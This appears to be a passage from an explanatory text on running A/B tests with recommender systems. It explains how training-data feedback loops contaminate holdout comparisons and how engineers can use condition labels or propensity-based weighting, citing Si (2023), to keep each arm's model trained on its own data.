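A holdout group needs its own training data as well as its own version of the product. If its recommender keeps training on everyone else's data, its recommendations will gradually reflect the behaviour it was meant to be compared with. Freezing the old model avoids this, but a frozen model gets worse as new videos arrive, which makes the new version look better than it is. Training the old model only on the holdout group keeps it current, although a small group provides little data. The platform also has to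 keep counting people who leave, because otherwise a version that drives away dissatisfied users may appear to have made the remaining ones happier.

All these designs depend on logs that record which condition produced each data point. Engineers can use that label to discard the other arm's records, or to weight records instead. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, trains a model to predict the probability that a record came from the treatment group, and uses it to weight the records. If 90% of records of a certain kind, such as a student watching a new video, come from the treatment group, each one counts as 0.9 of a record in training the treatment model and 0.1 in training the control model. Each model then learns from the mix of situations that its own version creates, and records typical of both versions remain useful to both. Brennan and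 colleagues caution that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

These weights, like the weights for exposure, do not correct for influences on the responses themselves. A model trained on the autoplay data therefore also needs the setting as an input, or it will keep predicting 55% for everyone.

If the Chinese platform labelled the views that followed a boosted reminder, its engineers could still use those labels after the trial ended. They could retrain the recommender without those views and check whether it still recommended more games at three in the morning.
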